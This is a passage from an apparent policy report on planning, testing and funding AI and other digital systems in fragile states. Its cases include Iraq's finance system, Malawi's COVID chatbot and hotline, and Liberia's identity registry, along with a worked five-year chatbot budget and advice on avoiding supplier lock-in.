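The finance ministry kept using its old system. According to SIGIR's *Interim Report on Efforts and Further Actions Needed* (2007), embassy officials told the auditors that the new system once stopped for a month and "nobody noticed". USAID and BearingPoint replied that running old and new systems side by side is normal until the new one has proved itself. That is normal for a few months, but after more than three years it suggests that nobody's work depended on the new system.

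In May 2007 kidnappers took BearingPoint's project leader and four of his guards from the finance ministry building. The ministry did not encourage its staff to return to the data centre, and the system stopped. USAID suspended the work in late June. The embassy ordered a suspension in July because of the kidnapping and because the Iraqi government did not support the system.

The auditors first put the cost above $38 million and later revised it to about $26 million. They could not give an exact figure because BearingPoint reported the cost of all its work for USAID as a single line. The firm estimated that security accounted for 53 percent of its $22 million share. USAID strongly disagreed with the audit, maintaining that the system had worked to a high degree, that a war zone required a flexible contract, and that the Iraqis were responsible for adapting the system to their needs. SIGIR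 answered that those needs should have been part of the design, not left until the end of three years of development.

The two sides agreed to restart the system in January 2008. By December 2008 it was still not fully operational and the national roll-out was 41 months overdue, according to the USAID Office of Inspector General's *Audit of USAID/Iraq's Economic Governance II Program* (2009). USAID had set aside $19 million for the system but had no record of the technical review that its rules require for projects above $100,000. Four officers had supervised the contract in four years, and their files contained too little for a successor to learn much from.

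The war explains much of this, including the cost and the flight of the clerks, but not why the Americans ignored the Fund's advice in 2003. Access to the ministry got harder as violence grew, so the first months were the best time to sit with Iraqi accountants and write down what they did. An AI project whose launch date has already been reported in the press is under the same pressure to skip that step.

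### Ethiopia's smaller steps

Stephen Peterson, who ran a Harvard project in Ethiopia's finance ministry for about twelve years from the late 1990s, also with USAID money, took the opposite approach. He distinguishes process innovation, where a government buys a package and reorganises itself to fit, from process change, where it improves its existing procedures and then automates them. Ethiopia's accounting was old-fashioned but disciplined, and clerks knew it. Peterson's team first tidied the budget categories and bookkeeping, then trained people in them and wrote modest software to match. They extended the system from the federal government to the regions and then the districts, at a pace the offices could manage.

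The gap at each step was small, because each version of the software required little beyond what clerks already did. But the approach was slow, and a custom-built system depends on the few programmers who know it. Peterson is also judging his own project, and Ethiopia had a strong chain of command that few fragile states can match, so his account shows only that the method can work.

A government can still replace a system that fits with one that looks more modern. Ethiopia kept its home-made system running after the American project ended in 2008, but then began to move federal bodies to a commercial package from Oracle, the kind of system Peterson had argued against. Many districts continued to use the home-made one.

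### Reform in appearance only

*Building State Capability* (2017), by the development researchers Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock, offers a theory of that preference for modern looks. It describes governments that adopt the outward form of a reform without its function. The book calls this isomorphic mimicry, after harmless snakes that are protected by having evolved the colours of venomous ones. A ministry may, for example, get a loan by setting up an anti-corruption agency, even if the agency prosecutes no one.

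A donor can confirm in one visit that a law, a unit or a piece of software exists, but finding out whether it works takes years and may embarrass everyone, including the donor. Officials therefore learn that creating the law, unit or software is safe and rewarded, while trying something unfamiliar that might work is risky. Another danger in this theory is premature load-bearing, in which outsiders demand so much of a young institution that it collapses. Andrews's research on African budget reforms fits the theory. He found that governments had improved their laws and procedures more than their practice, and did better at preparing budgets than at carrying them out.

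Iraq's case is slightly different. There the donor wanted the form, and the finance ministry barely bothered to pretend.

For AI, the theory predicts that strategies, ethics principles and launch events will arrive well before salaries for people who read the system logs. It also predicts that ministries will prefer a public chatbot, which a minister can demonstrate, to a year spent correcting the benefits register. Rules can also be adopted without the means to make them work. *Artificial intelligence and access to justice in fragile and conflict-affected situations* (Walsh and de Klerk Wolters, 2026), a report for the Geneva security-governance centre DCAF, points out that the EU's AI Act depends on many other laws and on regulators able to enforce them. More than a third of fragile and conflict-affected countries have no data protection law. A parliament that copied the Act without those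 supporting laws and regulators would gain little beyond the text. Similarly, a rule that a human must approve every AI decision achieves little if that person has two hundred decisions to approve in a morning.

Almost any failure can look like mimicry afterwards, which is a weakness of the theory. Function can also follow form later, as when a journalist uses a neglected law to force a ministry to reply. A donor can separate the cases by asking what has changed since the strategy appeared. A new post in the budget, a corrected decision or a tool switched off after bad results would be evidence of function. Sierra Leone's choice to assess its readiness before drafting its strategy is mildly encouraging, and the test will be whether the government stops or scales back anything because of the findings.

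### Checks that only AI needs

Heeks's seven dimensions were made for software that follows fixed rules. An AI tool can appear to fit on all seven and still fail because it works poorly in one language or was trained on data from people unlike its users. Checks for these problems belong under information and skills, but they require testing the tool as well as discussing it.

Language is the first thing to check, because AI models in general handle some languages poorly. Walsh and de Klerk Wolters warn that models are far less accurate in languages with little training text, and that speakers of rarer languages may get more errors and invented content in transcripts and translations. They give no test figures, but *AfroBench* (Ojo and colleagues, 2025) tested language models across 64 African languages and found that they performed clearly worse than in English on most tasks, with the gap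 linked to how much text exists in each language. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones tested, so the exact scores are out of date, but the ranking of languages by risk is still a sensible guide to which ones a ministry should test hardest.

Speech recognition adds its own errors. In November 2025 Meta released Omnilingual ASR, an open speech recogniser for more than 1,600 languages, and reported fewer than 10 wrong characters in every 100 for 78 percent of them. The error rate was higher for the other 350 or so. The tool is a big advance for languages that had none, but if errors fell at random, a 10 percent character error rate would spoil about 41 percent of five-letter words. Real errors cluster, so the share is lower, but a single error in a word like "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

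Errors also build up from one step to the next. A voice chatbot has to recognise the question, often translate it, find the answer and translate it back. If each of the four steps is right 95 percent of the time and the errors are independent, the chatbot gets all four right about 81 percent of the time. A supplier's accuracy figure for one step therefore overstates the accuracy claimants will get.

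No published benchmark covers a given ministry's rules in a given valley's dialect, so the ministry has to run its own test. Clerks can write down real questions at the counter for a few weeks, in the words people use. Two people who know both the language and the rules then mark the answers separately, and sort the wrong ones into harmless and harmful. Three details of the test are easy to get wrong:

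- **Report each language separately.** Scores of 95, 93 and 58 percent average 82, which hides the fact that one community is getting bad advice.
- **Ask enough questions.** If a test of 100 questions finds no harmful answer, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent, by a standard statistical rule of thumb (three divided by the number of questions). With 300 questions the ceiling is 1 percent. For a service that answers 5,000 questions a month, that is still up to 50 harmful answers.
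- **Include questions that have no answer.** People ask about benefits that don't exist or that ended last year, and a model that invents a reply to them is dangerous even if it knows the real rules well.

The next check is whether local cases resemble the ones the system learned from. A model trained before a war to predict poverty from housing and phone use may misjudge people who have since fled their houses and sold their phones. Walsh and de Klerk Wolters cite predictive policing experiments that reproduced ethnic and racial bias, both when the data were prejudiced and when they were only incomplete. Before launch, the project team can test the tool on past local cases with known outcomes and compare its errors by district, sex and language group. The team should repeat the test after any shock that changes how people live, such as a flood, a currency collapse or a new front line.

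The final check is of the ministry's own records. Scanning software reads clean paper files well, but if it misreads one digit in 100, about a tenth of ten-digit identity numbers will be wrong, and some of those will belong to someone else. Even a legible file may be out of date, describing a household as it was nine years ago. To test for this, officials can draw 100 files at random and try to find the people in them. If 20 have died, moved or had children the file doesn't mention, no model will make the register accurate. A sample of files can't reveal people who are missing from the register, so officials also have to start from a village and check how many of its residents are registered.

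These checks would probably take a small team a few weeks. They also test whether the ministry can do the same work after launch, since a ministry that can't find two qualified markers for each language beforehand won't have them afterwards either.

### Matching the use to the conditions

A project can fail the score and the tests because the place isn't ready for that use of AI, though it may be ready for another. Walsh and de Klerk Wolters sort uses of AI in justice systems by three sets of conditions, based on infrastructure, human capacity and governance. They drew on more than thirty interviews and a wide reading of the literature. They offer these scenarios, which they have not tested, as a way to imagine what is possible.

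| Scenario | Conditions | Uses they consider possible |
|---|---|---|
| Challenging circumstances | Mostly paper, frequent power cuts, few digital skills, no AI or privacy law | Legal information, help with drafting forms, digitising paper, documenting human rights abuses |
| Firmer foundations | Some digitised services, spreading phone coverage, laws enforced selectively | Transcription and translation, records of customary courts, sorting case backlogs, fast-tracking simple civil documents |
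| High aspirations | Linked government systems, mostly reliable power, privacy law in force, audits of AI | Linking the systems of police, prosecutors and courts, spotting inconsistent judgments |

The order of the rows is broadly convincing. The uses in the last row need data from several institutions, and a fault in one of them spreads to all those institutions. Iraq's budget system belonged in that row because it linked dozens of ministries and provinces, but the Americans built it under the conditions in the first row.

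The paper's case for legal chatbots is more doubtful, because a tool that needs little infrastructure can still be risky. The paper assigns them to the weakest setting because they need only a phone and a connection, and suggests that free multilingual chatbots with voice may be all some places need. But it also acknowledges that models perform worst in rare languages, which are common in such places. People with no lawyer nearby are also the least likely to catch a wrong answer.

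Their best example limits that risk by design. In Malawi, which is not on the World Bank's fragile list but shares many of the problems, the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice and the Women Lawyers Association are piloting an app for women and girls. It helps victims of domestic abuse draft an application for a protection order, then connects them with a lawyer who works for free. Malawi has fewer than 1,000 lawyers for some 22 million people, and the app saves them drafting time while keeping a lawyer involved. Its effect on how many women get protection is still unknown.

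Using AI to fast-track civil documents is riskier than it looks. Software would estimate which applications to replace lost papers are probably genuine, approve those quickly and send the rest to staff. Walsh and de Klerk Wolters note that this could push some groups disproportionately into the slower, more intrusive queue. People displaced by fighting would be especially likely to end up there, because they are the most likely to have no supporting papers. Walsh and de Klerk Wolters would allow this use only with regular fairness audits, a human in the process and a way to appeal. Those conditions require a stronger state than the one in their middle scenario, where enforcement is patchy.

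### Going ahead, shrinking or declining

The ministry and the donor now have a gap score, test results for each language, a sample of the records and some idea of which uses suit the conditions. They should go ahead if no single gap is large, the tool has passed in every language it will serve, and staff would miss it if it stopped. The last condition is a lesson from Iraq. If staff can't name a task that would pile up during a month's outage, the project has no users yet.

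Shrinking the project is the right answer when the gaps come from trying to do too much, as they did with the benefits chatbot. The usual ways are to serve staff before the public, to start with one language instead of three, and to answer questions about general rules before handling personal files. The smaller project should still be useful on its own, because the next phase may never happen.

A ministry should decline the remaining projects, in which redesign cannot close the largest gap. For example, a minister may want the names of people who complain, or a register may leave out a whole region. The ministry should also decline any tool whose harmful errors nobody could detect or reverse.

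The case against too much caution is serious. If AI can speed up development as much as the World Bank's economists think, each year of delay means a lot of lost progress. The health worker Bill Gates met in Rwanda will have to judge a child's fever tomorrow with or without an AI tool. Walsh and de Klerk Wolters are far more worried about the risks, but still conclude that "not using AI may come at a price, too". A ministry that refuses a supervised tool doesn't keep AI out, and its staff may use unsupervised tools instead. The two also cite a UNESCO survey from late 2023 in which 44 percent of judicial professionals in 96 countries said they used ChatGPT at work, while fewer than 10 percent had received any guidelines.

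The strength of this argument depends on the service people have now. Suppose clerks currently give wrong advice to 30 claimants in 100, and a tested tool would do so to 15. Rejecting the tool because 15 is too many would leave 15 more people badly advised. But the kind of error also matters. If most of the clerks' mistakes come to light at the next visit, while the tool wrongly tells five people that they don't qualify and they never come back, the tool could do more harm with half the errors. So the ministry needs to measure its current error rate, and find out what happens to the people who get wrong advice, before it can say how much harm waiting would do. Few proposals include that error rate, and a donor can reasonably ask for it first.

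The case for speed is strongest where there is no existing service to lose and mistakes are easy to correct, as with a first draft that a lawyer will read. It is weak for systems that decide who gets money or official papers, because a bad one takes away something people already have. In either case, if a design is rejected, the same grant could pay to correct the register, put the rules into one document and keep the satellite link on. This work would help claimants now and narrow the gaps for the next proposal.

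## Paying for the system after the grant ends

A tool that suits its office can still stop running when the grant ends, because the ministry must then pay the recurrent costs, which are what it takes each year to keep the tool working. Donors seldom plan to cover these costs, and ministries often learn late how large they are.

### Why donors pay for building

Donors usually can't pay bills that arrive after a grant's closing date. Aid budgets also tend to separate capital spending on lasting assets, such as servers, from recurrent spending on ongoing needs, such as wages and electricity. Capital spending appeals to donors because it ends. The officials who approve a project have to report results before the grant closes, and a launch is a visible result they can report. The World Bank's ratings of its own FMIS projects have the same bias toward early results because they leave out later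 use.

Aid projects often overlook running costs after completion, according to a report on maintaining aid-funded assets from DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry. The report contrasts them with the Sydney Opera House, which gets money for its running costs. *Ten lessons learnt*, a *BMJ Global Health* paper on phone services that the charity BBC Media Action handed to the Indian government in 2019, similarly found that plans for keeping such services going tend to cover capital and leave out running costs. It also found that projects often try the plans only near the end of a grant, when it is hard to change course.

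AI funding seems to be following the same pattern. Kunal Walia, in *Financing AI Transformation in LMICs* (2026), calls the development banks' AI investments "wide but thin", with many pilots, data centres and regulatory projects. His opinion piece relies on examples, so it can't show how much money goes to running costs.

Donors do have a reason for holding back. EBA's *Synthesis Report* (2021), from a Swedish expert group on aid, explains that when a partner can't pay to run a project, donors can either cover the full cost, which makes the country more dependent on aid at least for a while, or withdraw and perhaps let the service end. This choice is much easier before anyone relies on the service.

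### What an AI system costs each year

The bill for a hosted model grows with use. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of a word, for both the text the model reads and the text it writes. The text it reads includes the instructions and passages from the rules sent with each question. Speech costs extra. OpenAI's November 2026 price list, *Flagship models*, gives a price of about 1.7 cents a minute for live transcription.

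Messages can cost money too. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, let organisations reply to users for free from November 2024, then began charging again on 1 October 2026 (Meta, 2026). Under Meta's *Pricing on the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026), each phone number gets 1,000 free replies a month, and government bodies that Meta judges eligible pay nothing for further replies until 31 December 2027. If an organisation that owes money has no payment method on file, Meta stops delivering its replies once the free ones run out.

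Meta can change its messaging rates at the start of any quarter with a month's notice, while a ministry normally sets its budget once a year. In October 2026, Meta took Morocco out of its "Rest of Africa" price group. According to Gupshup (2026), a messaging company, the price there rose from $0.004 to $0.023 a message, nearly six times as much.

Hosting, connectivity and staff cost roughly the same however many people use the service. Connectivity costs alone can end a programme. According to ITWeb Africa's *Hefty fees derail Zambia's e-health programme*, a Zambian parliamentary committee heard that the communications regulator was charging a health programme commercial rates and that the programme's donors had decided to pull out. The health ministry prepared to go back to paper, although the programme had sped up test results for infants.

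The remaining costs are easy to forget because nothing breaks on the day a ministry stops paying them. Someone has to update the rules and documents the model uses, and markers have to keep testing its answers in every language. They also have to repeat the tests when the model changes, which happens often. OpenAI's *API Pricing* listed three text models at the top in June 2026, and by November none of them was among its flagship models. OpenAI may still have offered them, but a ministry should expect to change models once or twice a year. A contract can require notice before a developer retires a model, but the ministry still has to pay for the retest.

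A ministry that pays to adapt a commercial AI model may have to pay for the work again elsewhere when the provider retires that model. OpenAI, for example, no longer offers new users fine-tuning, which trains its models further on a customer's own examples. Existing customers can use their adapted models only until OpenAI retires the underlying models.

### A five-year budget

The budget below is for a hypothetical African ministry that launches a WhatsApp chatbot in January 2027. The chatbot answers 100,000 questions a month about benefits, in three languages. A donor pays for everything until the end of 2028.

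For each answer, the model reads 6,000 tokens and writes 500. That costs 1.7 cents at OpenAI's November 2026 price for GPT-6.2 Sol, which is $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. A reply costs 0.4 cents at the "Rest of Africa" rate for routine messages listed in Alibaba Cloud's *Rule updates*. Meta applies the same rate to replies. The ministry qualifies for Meta's exemption in the first year. The other amounts are assumptions that a real team should replace with local quotes.

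| US dollars | Year 1 | Year 2 | Each of years 3–5 | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building the system | 150,000 | 0 | 0 | 150,000 |
| Model use | 20,400 | 20,400 | 20,400 | 102,000 |
| WhatsApp replies | 0 | 4,800 | 4,800 | 19,200 |
| Hosting and log storage | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 30,000 |
| Connectivity | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 15,000 |
| Two officers | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
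| Testing every quarter | 3,600 | 3,600 | 3,600 | 18,000 |
| Updating rules and data | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Two model changes a year | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 25,000 |
| **Total** | **212,000** | **66,800** | **66,800** | **479,200** |
| **Who pays** | Donor | Donor | Ministry | |

The testing budget covers two markers per language, paid $30 a day, who spend five days marking 300 answers four times a year. Each model change adds the cost of another round of marking and some of the supplier's time.

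From January 2029 the ministry must find $66,800 a year, or $200,400 over three years. That would pay almost seven more officers at the salaries in the table. The model accounts for less than a third of the yearly cost, so a proposal that includes only the model's price would leave out most of the cost.

The choice of model can matter more than anything else in the table. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest model on the list, costs four times as much per token and would raise the model line to $81,600. GPT-6 Luna is listed only at a half-price rate that OpenAI is phasing out, and doubling that rate gives a model line of about $1,000. The ministry can use Luna only if it passes the tests in all three languages. Meta estimates that a model from another company costs 2 to 9 cents a message, depending on complexity, but Meta sells a rival service and gains if the alternatives look expensive.

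Popularity and exchange rates are harder to control. If the local currency loses 30 percent of its value against the dollar after the ministry takes over, a dollar that cost 100 units of local money will cost 100 ÷ 0.7, or about 143 units, and everything priced in dollars will become 43 percent more expensive in local money. In this budget, the model, the replies and the hosting are priced in dollars and total $31,200.

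| Year 3 | Cost in local money | Change |
|---|---|---|
| As planned | 6.68 million | |
| Use doubles | 9.20 million | +38% |
| Currency falls 30% | 8.02 million | +20% |
| Both | 11.62 million | +74% |

The ministry can't avoid the exchange risk by asking to be billed in its own currency, because Meta accepts 16 currencies for WhatsApp accounts and none of them is African. A finance ministry short of dollars may also pay for fuel or medicine first and leave the chatbot's bill unpaid, even though the chatbot has a budget line.

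Prices can also fall. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that OpenAI cut the price of the cheapest version of its GPT-5.6 model by about 80 percent in July 2026. Year five may therefore cost a ministry less than the table suggests, but signing a contract on that assumption would be unwise.

### Hosted or open-weight

A ministry that runs an open-weight model replaces usage-based fees with a mostly fixed cost. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), a paper on the economics of language models, explains that a model needs a minimum number of GPUs, the specialised chips on which it runs, just to fit in memory, and the owner pays for them even when nobody is using the model. If the ministry rents the chips, the cost is still recurrent.

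Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, reports a median rent of $1.60 an hour in November 2026 for widely used chips from 2020 to 2023. Renting two all year, one as a spare, would cost about $28,000 and could serve a fairly small model. An engineer who can keep them working might cost another $15,000, bringing the total to about $43,000, compared with $20,400 for the hosted model in the table. The two options would cost the same at roughly 210,000 answers a month, double the planned use, if the chips could handle that load.

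That break-even point rises with the rent. IntuitionLabs' *Cloud GPU Rental Prices*, a vendor's summary, gives a median of $4.17 an hour for one popular chip, the H100, at specialist providers, and $7.89 at the largest cloud companies. At $4.17, the break-even point is about 430,000 answers a month. Chips can also be hard to find. *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that when SemiAnalysis asked providers for a block of 64 chips in spring 2026, half were sold out. A ministry needs far fewer, but it would be bidding in the same market.

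Published comparisons favour self-hosting more strongly because they describe much larger services. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) estimates that running one large assistant on its operator's own machines costs about $200,000 a year, excluding engineers, against $6 million at a hosted model's list price. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) finds that a single consumer chip could answer 10 million document-search questions a month for $290 of electricity, where cheap hosted models would cost $1,900 to $15,000. At the ministry's volume, a hundredth of that, the hosted bill would be $19 to $150 a month, too little to justify hiring an engineer to avoid it.

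Buying machines is also tempting because it fits the donor's rules. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) puts the chips for a large open-weight model at $60,000 to $240,000. A donor can pay that out of a capital budget before the grant closes, and the yearly bill then looks small. But the ministry still has to pay for power, cooling and an engineer, and it will probably have to replace the machines a few years after the donor leaves.

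Some clouds sell open-weight models by the token, which suits a small ministry better than either extreme. *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (2026) found one such model 13.6 times cheaper per request than a proprietary one on the same cloud. The ministry pays only for what it uses and can move the same model to another host if the price rises. The model also changes only when the ministry chooses, which would save most of the $5,000 listed in the table for model changes.

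For a service the size of the one in the illustration, paying by the token is the safer way to start. Self-hosting makes sense when use is high and steady, or when the records are too sensitive to send abroad.

### Malawi's chatbot and its unpaid call centre

Malawi's health ministry launched a WhatsApp chatbot on 29 May 2020, eight weeks after the country's first COVID-19 case. It followed fixed rules rather than using a language model. People picked options from a menu in English or Chichewa and got prepared answers, mostly case numbers, with some advice on symptoms. They could also register themselves as suspected cases. Ndemera, Hsieh, Chirwa and colleagues examined its records in *Describing a National Chatbot Deployed by the Ministry of Health in Malawi* (*Journal of Medical Internet Research*, July 2026).

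Users accessed the chatbot's functions 347,117 times in the three years to May 2023. Each entry into a function counted as one access, so the number of people was smaller and is unknown. Use peaked at 9,493 accesses on 19 July 2020, during the first wave. About 71 percent of accesses were for statistics.

The chatbot was offline on 407 of 1,070 days, or 38 percent. The dates in the study give three outages:

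- 24 August to 15 September 2020, during early development;
- 1 February to 16 December 2021;
- 23 March to 3 May 2023.

Together these come to 384 days. The 23-day difference equals the length of the first outage, so the total may include that outage twice. Either way, the chatbot was unavailable for more than a third of the period.

The second outage lasted more than ten months and covered the start of the country's vaccination campaign. Health workers gave the first doses on 11 March 2021 and began second doses on 4 June. During the outage, people who wrote to the official WhatsApp number got no help. When the chatbot returned, it could also answer vaccine questions and take reports of rumours. Ndemera and colleagues think the outage probably damaged trust and may have pushed people towards worse sources, but they had no data on either.

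A government call centre for the same emergency also shut down from 27 February to 3 July 2021 because of unpaid bills. The ministry therefore had neither service for about four months during a vaccination campaign.

The study does not give the cause of the chatbot's outages. Lack of money may have been the cause, since another part of the same emergency response couldn't pay its bills. But the chatbot came back with new functions, so the ministry might have taken it down to rebuild it. It's also possible that a technical fault took months to fix. The case is firm evidence that unpaid bills can stop an emergency service, but only suggestive evidence that they stopped the chatbot.

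A third service, a nurse hotline called Chipatala cha pa Foni ("health centre by phone"), handled much of the work. Nearly 80,000 people used it during the pandemic, compared with 6,736 for the call centre, and the study does not mention it being suspended. The hotline recorded 2,196 calls from people describing symptoms such as fever and cough, while the chatbot recorded two symptom reports, which suggests that people who felt ill wanted to talk to someone.

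### Making the ministry's share real

The hotline is also the best-documented case of a government in the region taking over the running costs. VillageReach, an American charity, started it in one district in 2011. In 2017 the ministry agreed to own, pay for and run it, and the transfer was complete by December 2020, according to *Identifying Positive Practices to Institutionalize Social Innovation in the Malawian Health System* (van Niekerk, Manderson and colleagues, 2024). The ministry named an official to lead the change, VillageReach lent a full-time staff member, and a committee of all the partners met every quarter.

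An outside consultant evaluated the transfer in late 2021. VillageReach (2023) reports that quality had held up and demand was 24 percent higher than in the year before it. But budgeting was "still a challenge", and VillageReach was still servicing equipment and analysing data. Because VillageReach published these findings about its own programme, the problems it reports are more credible than the successes.

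Cheap calls were a large part of why the government could take over the hotline. According to GSMA, the mobile operators' association, telecoms were among the pilot's biggest costs until the operator Airtel began carrying the calls for free. VillageReach (2018) acknowledged that the cost might otherwise have stopped the government from taking over the hotline. The hotline therefore still depends on outside support, though a local phone company with Malawian customers is a steadier source than a grant.

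The basic safeguard is a recurrent budget line that the finance ministry accepts before anyone signs the grant. A promise from the health or welfare ministry isn't enough, because those ministries don't control the treasury. The evidence that this helps comes mostly from practitioners. The Asian Development Bank's self-evaluation, *Information Technology Development Project*, concludes that government funding for both capital and operations can encourage ownership and make projects last, and attributes poor results partly to inadequate financial plans. The World Bank also advises governments to match their AI plans to what their budgets can carry. But even a written commitment to pay did not end the budget problems in Malawi.

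A budget line also only permits spending, and the treasury still has to release the cash. Iraq's satellite links stopped working because the government didn't pay the fees. A better test of whether the government will pay is whether the ministry has already paid some bills while the donor is still involved. This is the main argument for a donor share that falls each year. In the worked budget, the donor spends $128,800 on running costs in the first two years and then stops. It could spread the same sum over four years, paying all of the running costs in the first year, then 50, 30 and 20 percent in the next three.

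| Ministry pays (US dollars) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor stops after year two | 0 | 0 | 66,800 | 66,800 | 66,800 |
| Donor's share falls each year | 0 | 33,400 | 46,760 | 53,440 | 66,800 |

Neither side pays more in total. The ministry gets its first bill a year earlier, and the bill is half the size. If the ministry doesn't pay, the donor finds out while the implementer is still working on the project and there is time to shrink the service. But the grant has to stay open for four years, which some donors' rules don't allow. The hotline's gradual transfer supports the idea, but no comparison shows that reducing the donor's share gradually works better than ending it suddenly. A ministry can also keep up its payments for a few years by taking money from something else.

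BBC Media Action's work in India supports the narrower point that projects benefit from testing their revenue plans early. In 2012, with three and a half years of donor funding left, it tried charging users for its health messages and training. Mobile operators kept 80 to 90 percent of the revenue, and the rest didn't cover the cost of finding customers in poor villages. Because the plan failed early, the team had time to persuade the government to pay for the calls, and the government got a lower rate because it bought them in bulk.

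However, some services may be worth funding indefinitely, and insisting that a very poor country pay for everything could close a hotline that saves lives. EBA's report contrasts judging a project by whether the recipient can pay for it with weighing its costs against its contribution to overall welfare. A donor that decides on welfare grounds to keep funding a service should promise the money openly and for many years, because a ministry can plan around a ten-year commitment much more easily than around annual hints that the grant may continue.

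### Caps, fallbacks and closing down

A spending cap protects the rest of the ministry's budget, but on its own it shuts the service down when use is higher than planned. Suppose the ministry caps spending on model use and replies at the planned $25,200 a year, and use doubles in January. The money runs out at the end of June, and nobody gets an answer until the next budget. With monthly caps, the service would instead stop halfway through each month. The ministry therefore needs a rule for what to do as spending nears the cap. It could, for instance, limit each person to a few questions a day or answer common questions with prepared text that costs nothing to generate.

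Evidence on caps for AI services is scarce, and the nearest case again comes from India. Before taking over Kilkari, which sends recorded health advice to pregnant women and new mothers, the government limited it to one call a week, because a second would have doubled the call costs. It also spread the calls from 8 in the morning to 8:30 at night so that it needed fewer lines, although women had asked for particular times. And it used one simple form of Hindi, because recording in every local language cost too much. These savings kept Kilkari affordable with the 10 million subscribers it had by the handover, but some women presumably missed calls or understood less. A chatbot under the same pressure would probably lose its smaller languages first, and their speakers often have the fewest other ways to get help.

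A fallback provides the same help more cheaply when the main system stops. Malawi's nurse hotline is good evidence that one can work, since it was already running, people trusted it, and it could take over from the call centre. Hiring and training nurses after a chatbot has failed would be much harder. Most of a hotline's costs are local wages, so a fall in the currency affects it less. A hotline can't handle as many queries as a chatbot, but it doesn't need to, because most of the Malawian chatbot's users wanted the day's figures, which a radio announcer can read out.

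The last safeguard is a rule, agreed at the start, for closing the service in an orderly way. It should name the official who must act and the trigger for acting, such as two missed quarterly payments or funds still not released 90 days before the donor leaves. That official then tells users when the service will close and where to go instead, saves the logs, settles the bills and keeps control of the phone number so that a fraudster can't use it to pose as the ministry.

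Donors can arrange for a system to continue after their funding ends if they plan for it. In September 2024 the American charity evaluator GiveWell began winding down its support for a programme in Pakistan that paid families small sums for vaccinating their children, with an end date of June 2025. GiveWell expected the programme's electronic vaccination register to continue without its money, and the implementer was to hand the register over to the provincial government of Sindh during 2025. The plan gave about nine months' notice and kept the part of the programme with lasting value. GiveWell said it would follow the transfer during 2025, but it will take some years after that to learn whether Sindh keeps paying for the register.

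## Writing contracts that allow a change of supplier

A ministry that has found the money for a system may still depend entirely on the firm that built it. Supplier lock-in means that changing supplier costs so much that the buyer must accept the present supplier's terms. The cost of switching also limits how much the supplier can overcharge. If moving the benefits chatbot to another firm would cost $60,000, and the ministry expects to use it for three more years, the present supplier can charge almost $20,000 a year more than a rival before switching would save the ministry money. For a service that costs $66,800 a year, that is a premium of about 30 percent. A good contract reduces this premium by lowering the cost of switching.

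The World Bank's *Technical Procurement Guidance for DPI and Integral Digital Services* (2026), which advises governments on buying shared systems such as digital identity, distinguishes dependence on a firm from dependence on a product. A government may be able to choose among five maintenance companies but still be unable to replace the database software that all five maintain.

### How lock-in forms

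Dependence on a supplier often starts with the data. A fingerprint system compares templates, which are short sets of measurements taken from each print, rather than images, and many suppliers store templates in a format that a rival's software can't read. If the agency also kept the original images in a standard format, a new supplier can make new templates from them. If it kept only the templates, it may have to call everyone back to give their fingerprints again.

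Changing the software requires its source code, the version that programmers can read and edit. Suppliers normally deliver only the version that computers run, and keep the source code unless the contract says otherwise. The ministry must then hire the original firm for each correction, at the price it sets. Even a ministry that has the code needs people who know how the parts fit together, which faults keep coming back and where the passwords are. Ministry staff never learn this if the supplier's engineers do all the repairs.

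When the ministry then needs another module or a few thousand more devices, only the present supplier can quickly make them work with the existing system. The ministry therefore buys without competition and has even more to replace if it changes supplier later.

Donor rules can limit the choice of supplier from the start. Some aid is tied, meaning the recipient must spend it on goods or services from the donor's country. Donor governments agreed in 2001 to untie most aid to the poorest countries, but the agreement exempted stand-alone technical assistance, which can include much IT advice. Loans can have a similar effect even without tying rules. According to *Biometrics and digital identity in Africa* (2025), from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, foreign firms dominate the continent's biometric systems, and governments often pay them with loans from lenders such as the World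 Bank, which creates dependencies that shape what governments buy.

### Liberia's identity register

Liberia's National Identification Registry says it cannot fully open its database, which holds the photographs and fingerprints of 640,000 people. Techno Brain, a Nairobi company, built the identity system for $5.9 million, and the government still owes it $1.7 million. Wea and Gebro's *National ID Card Rollout Continues to Be Held Up* reports the registry's claim that the company would release access only after the government paid, but includes no reply from the company. (Their articles print the company's name as Techno Brand.)

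The debt did more damage than its size suggests. In April 2025 President Joseph Boakai ordered all Liberians to register by August, and banks and phone companies began to demand the card. Fifteen centres in Monrovia each served about 85 people a day. At that pace, registering the city's adults would have taken more than three years. The World Bank had set aside $2 million for more centres, but Gebro and Wea report in *National ID Chaos* that the Bank's rules required the government to clear the debt first. A 70-year-old woman who needed a card to reach her savings left the registry's headquarters without one. Boakai suspended the rollout in June, and the legislature then left the $1.7 million out of the registry's 2026 budget.

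The government tried to get out by bringing in a new operator. In April 2026 it signed a ten-year concession with OeSD International, an Austrian firm, to build and run a national identity and civil registration system and eventually transfer it to the state. allAfrica's *Liberia* (2026) puts the value at about $52 million, while other reports put it at $54.7 million. OeSD would take 65 percent of certain revenues, or about $69.5 million of a projected $107 million. According to *How a $54 Million Deal Nearly Handed Liberia's Identity Registry* (Sieh, 2026), nobody had bid for the job, and the Austrian company that signed had share capital of €35,000. A House of Representatives committee found more than 40 defects in the deal, and the House rejected it in November.

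The deal has nearly collapsed, but government officials defended it at a Senate hearing on 2 December. At the same hearing, the registry's founding director objected to the lack of competitive bidding (Koinyeneh, 2026, *Liberia*).

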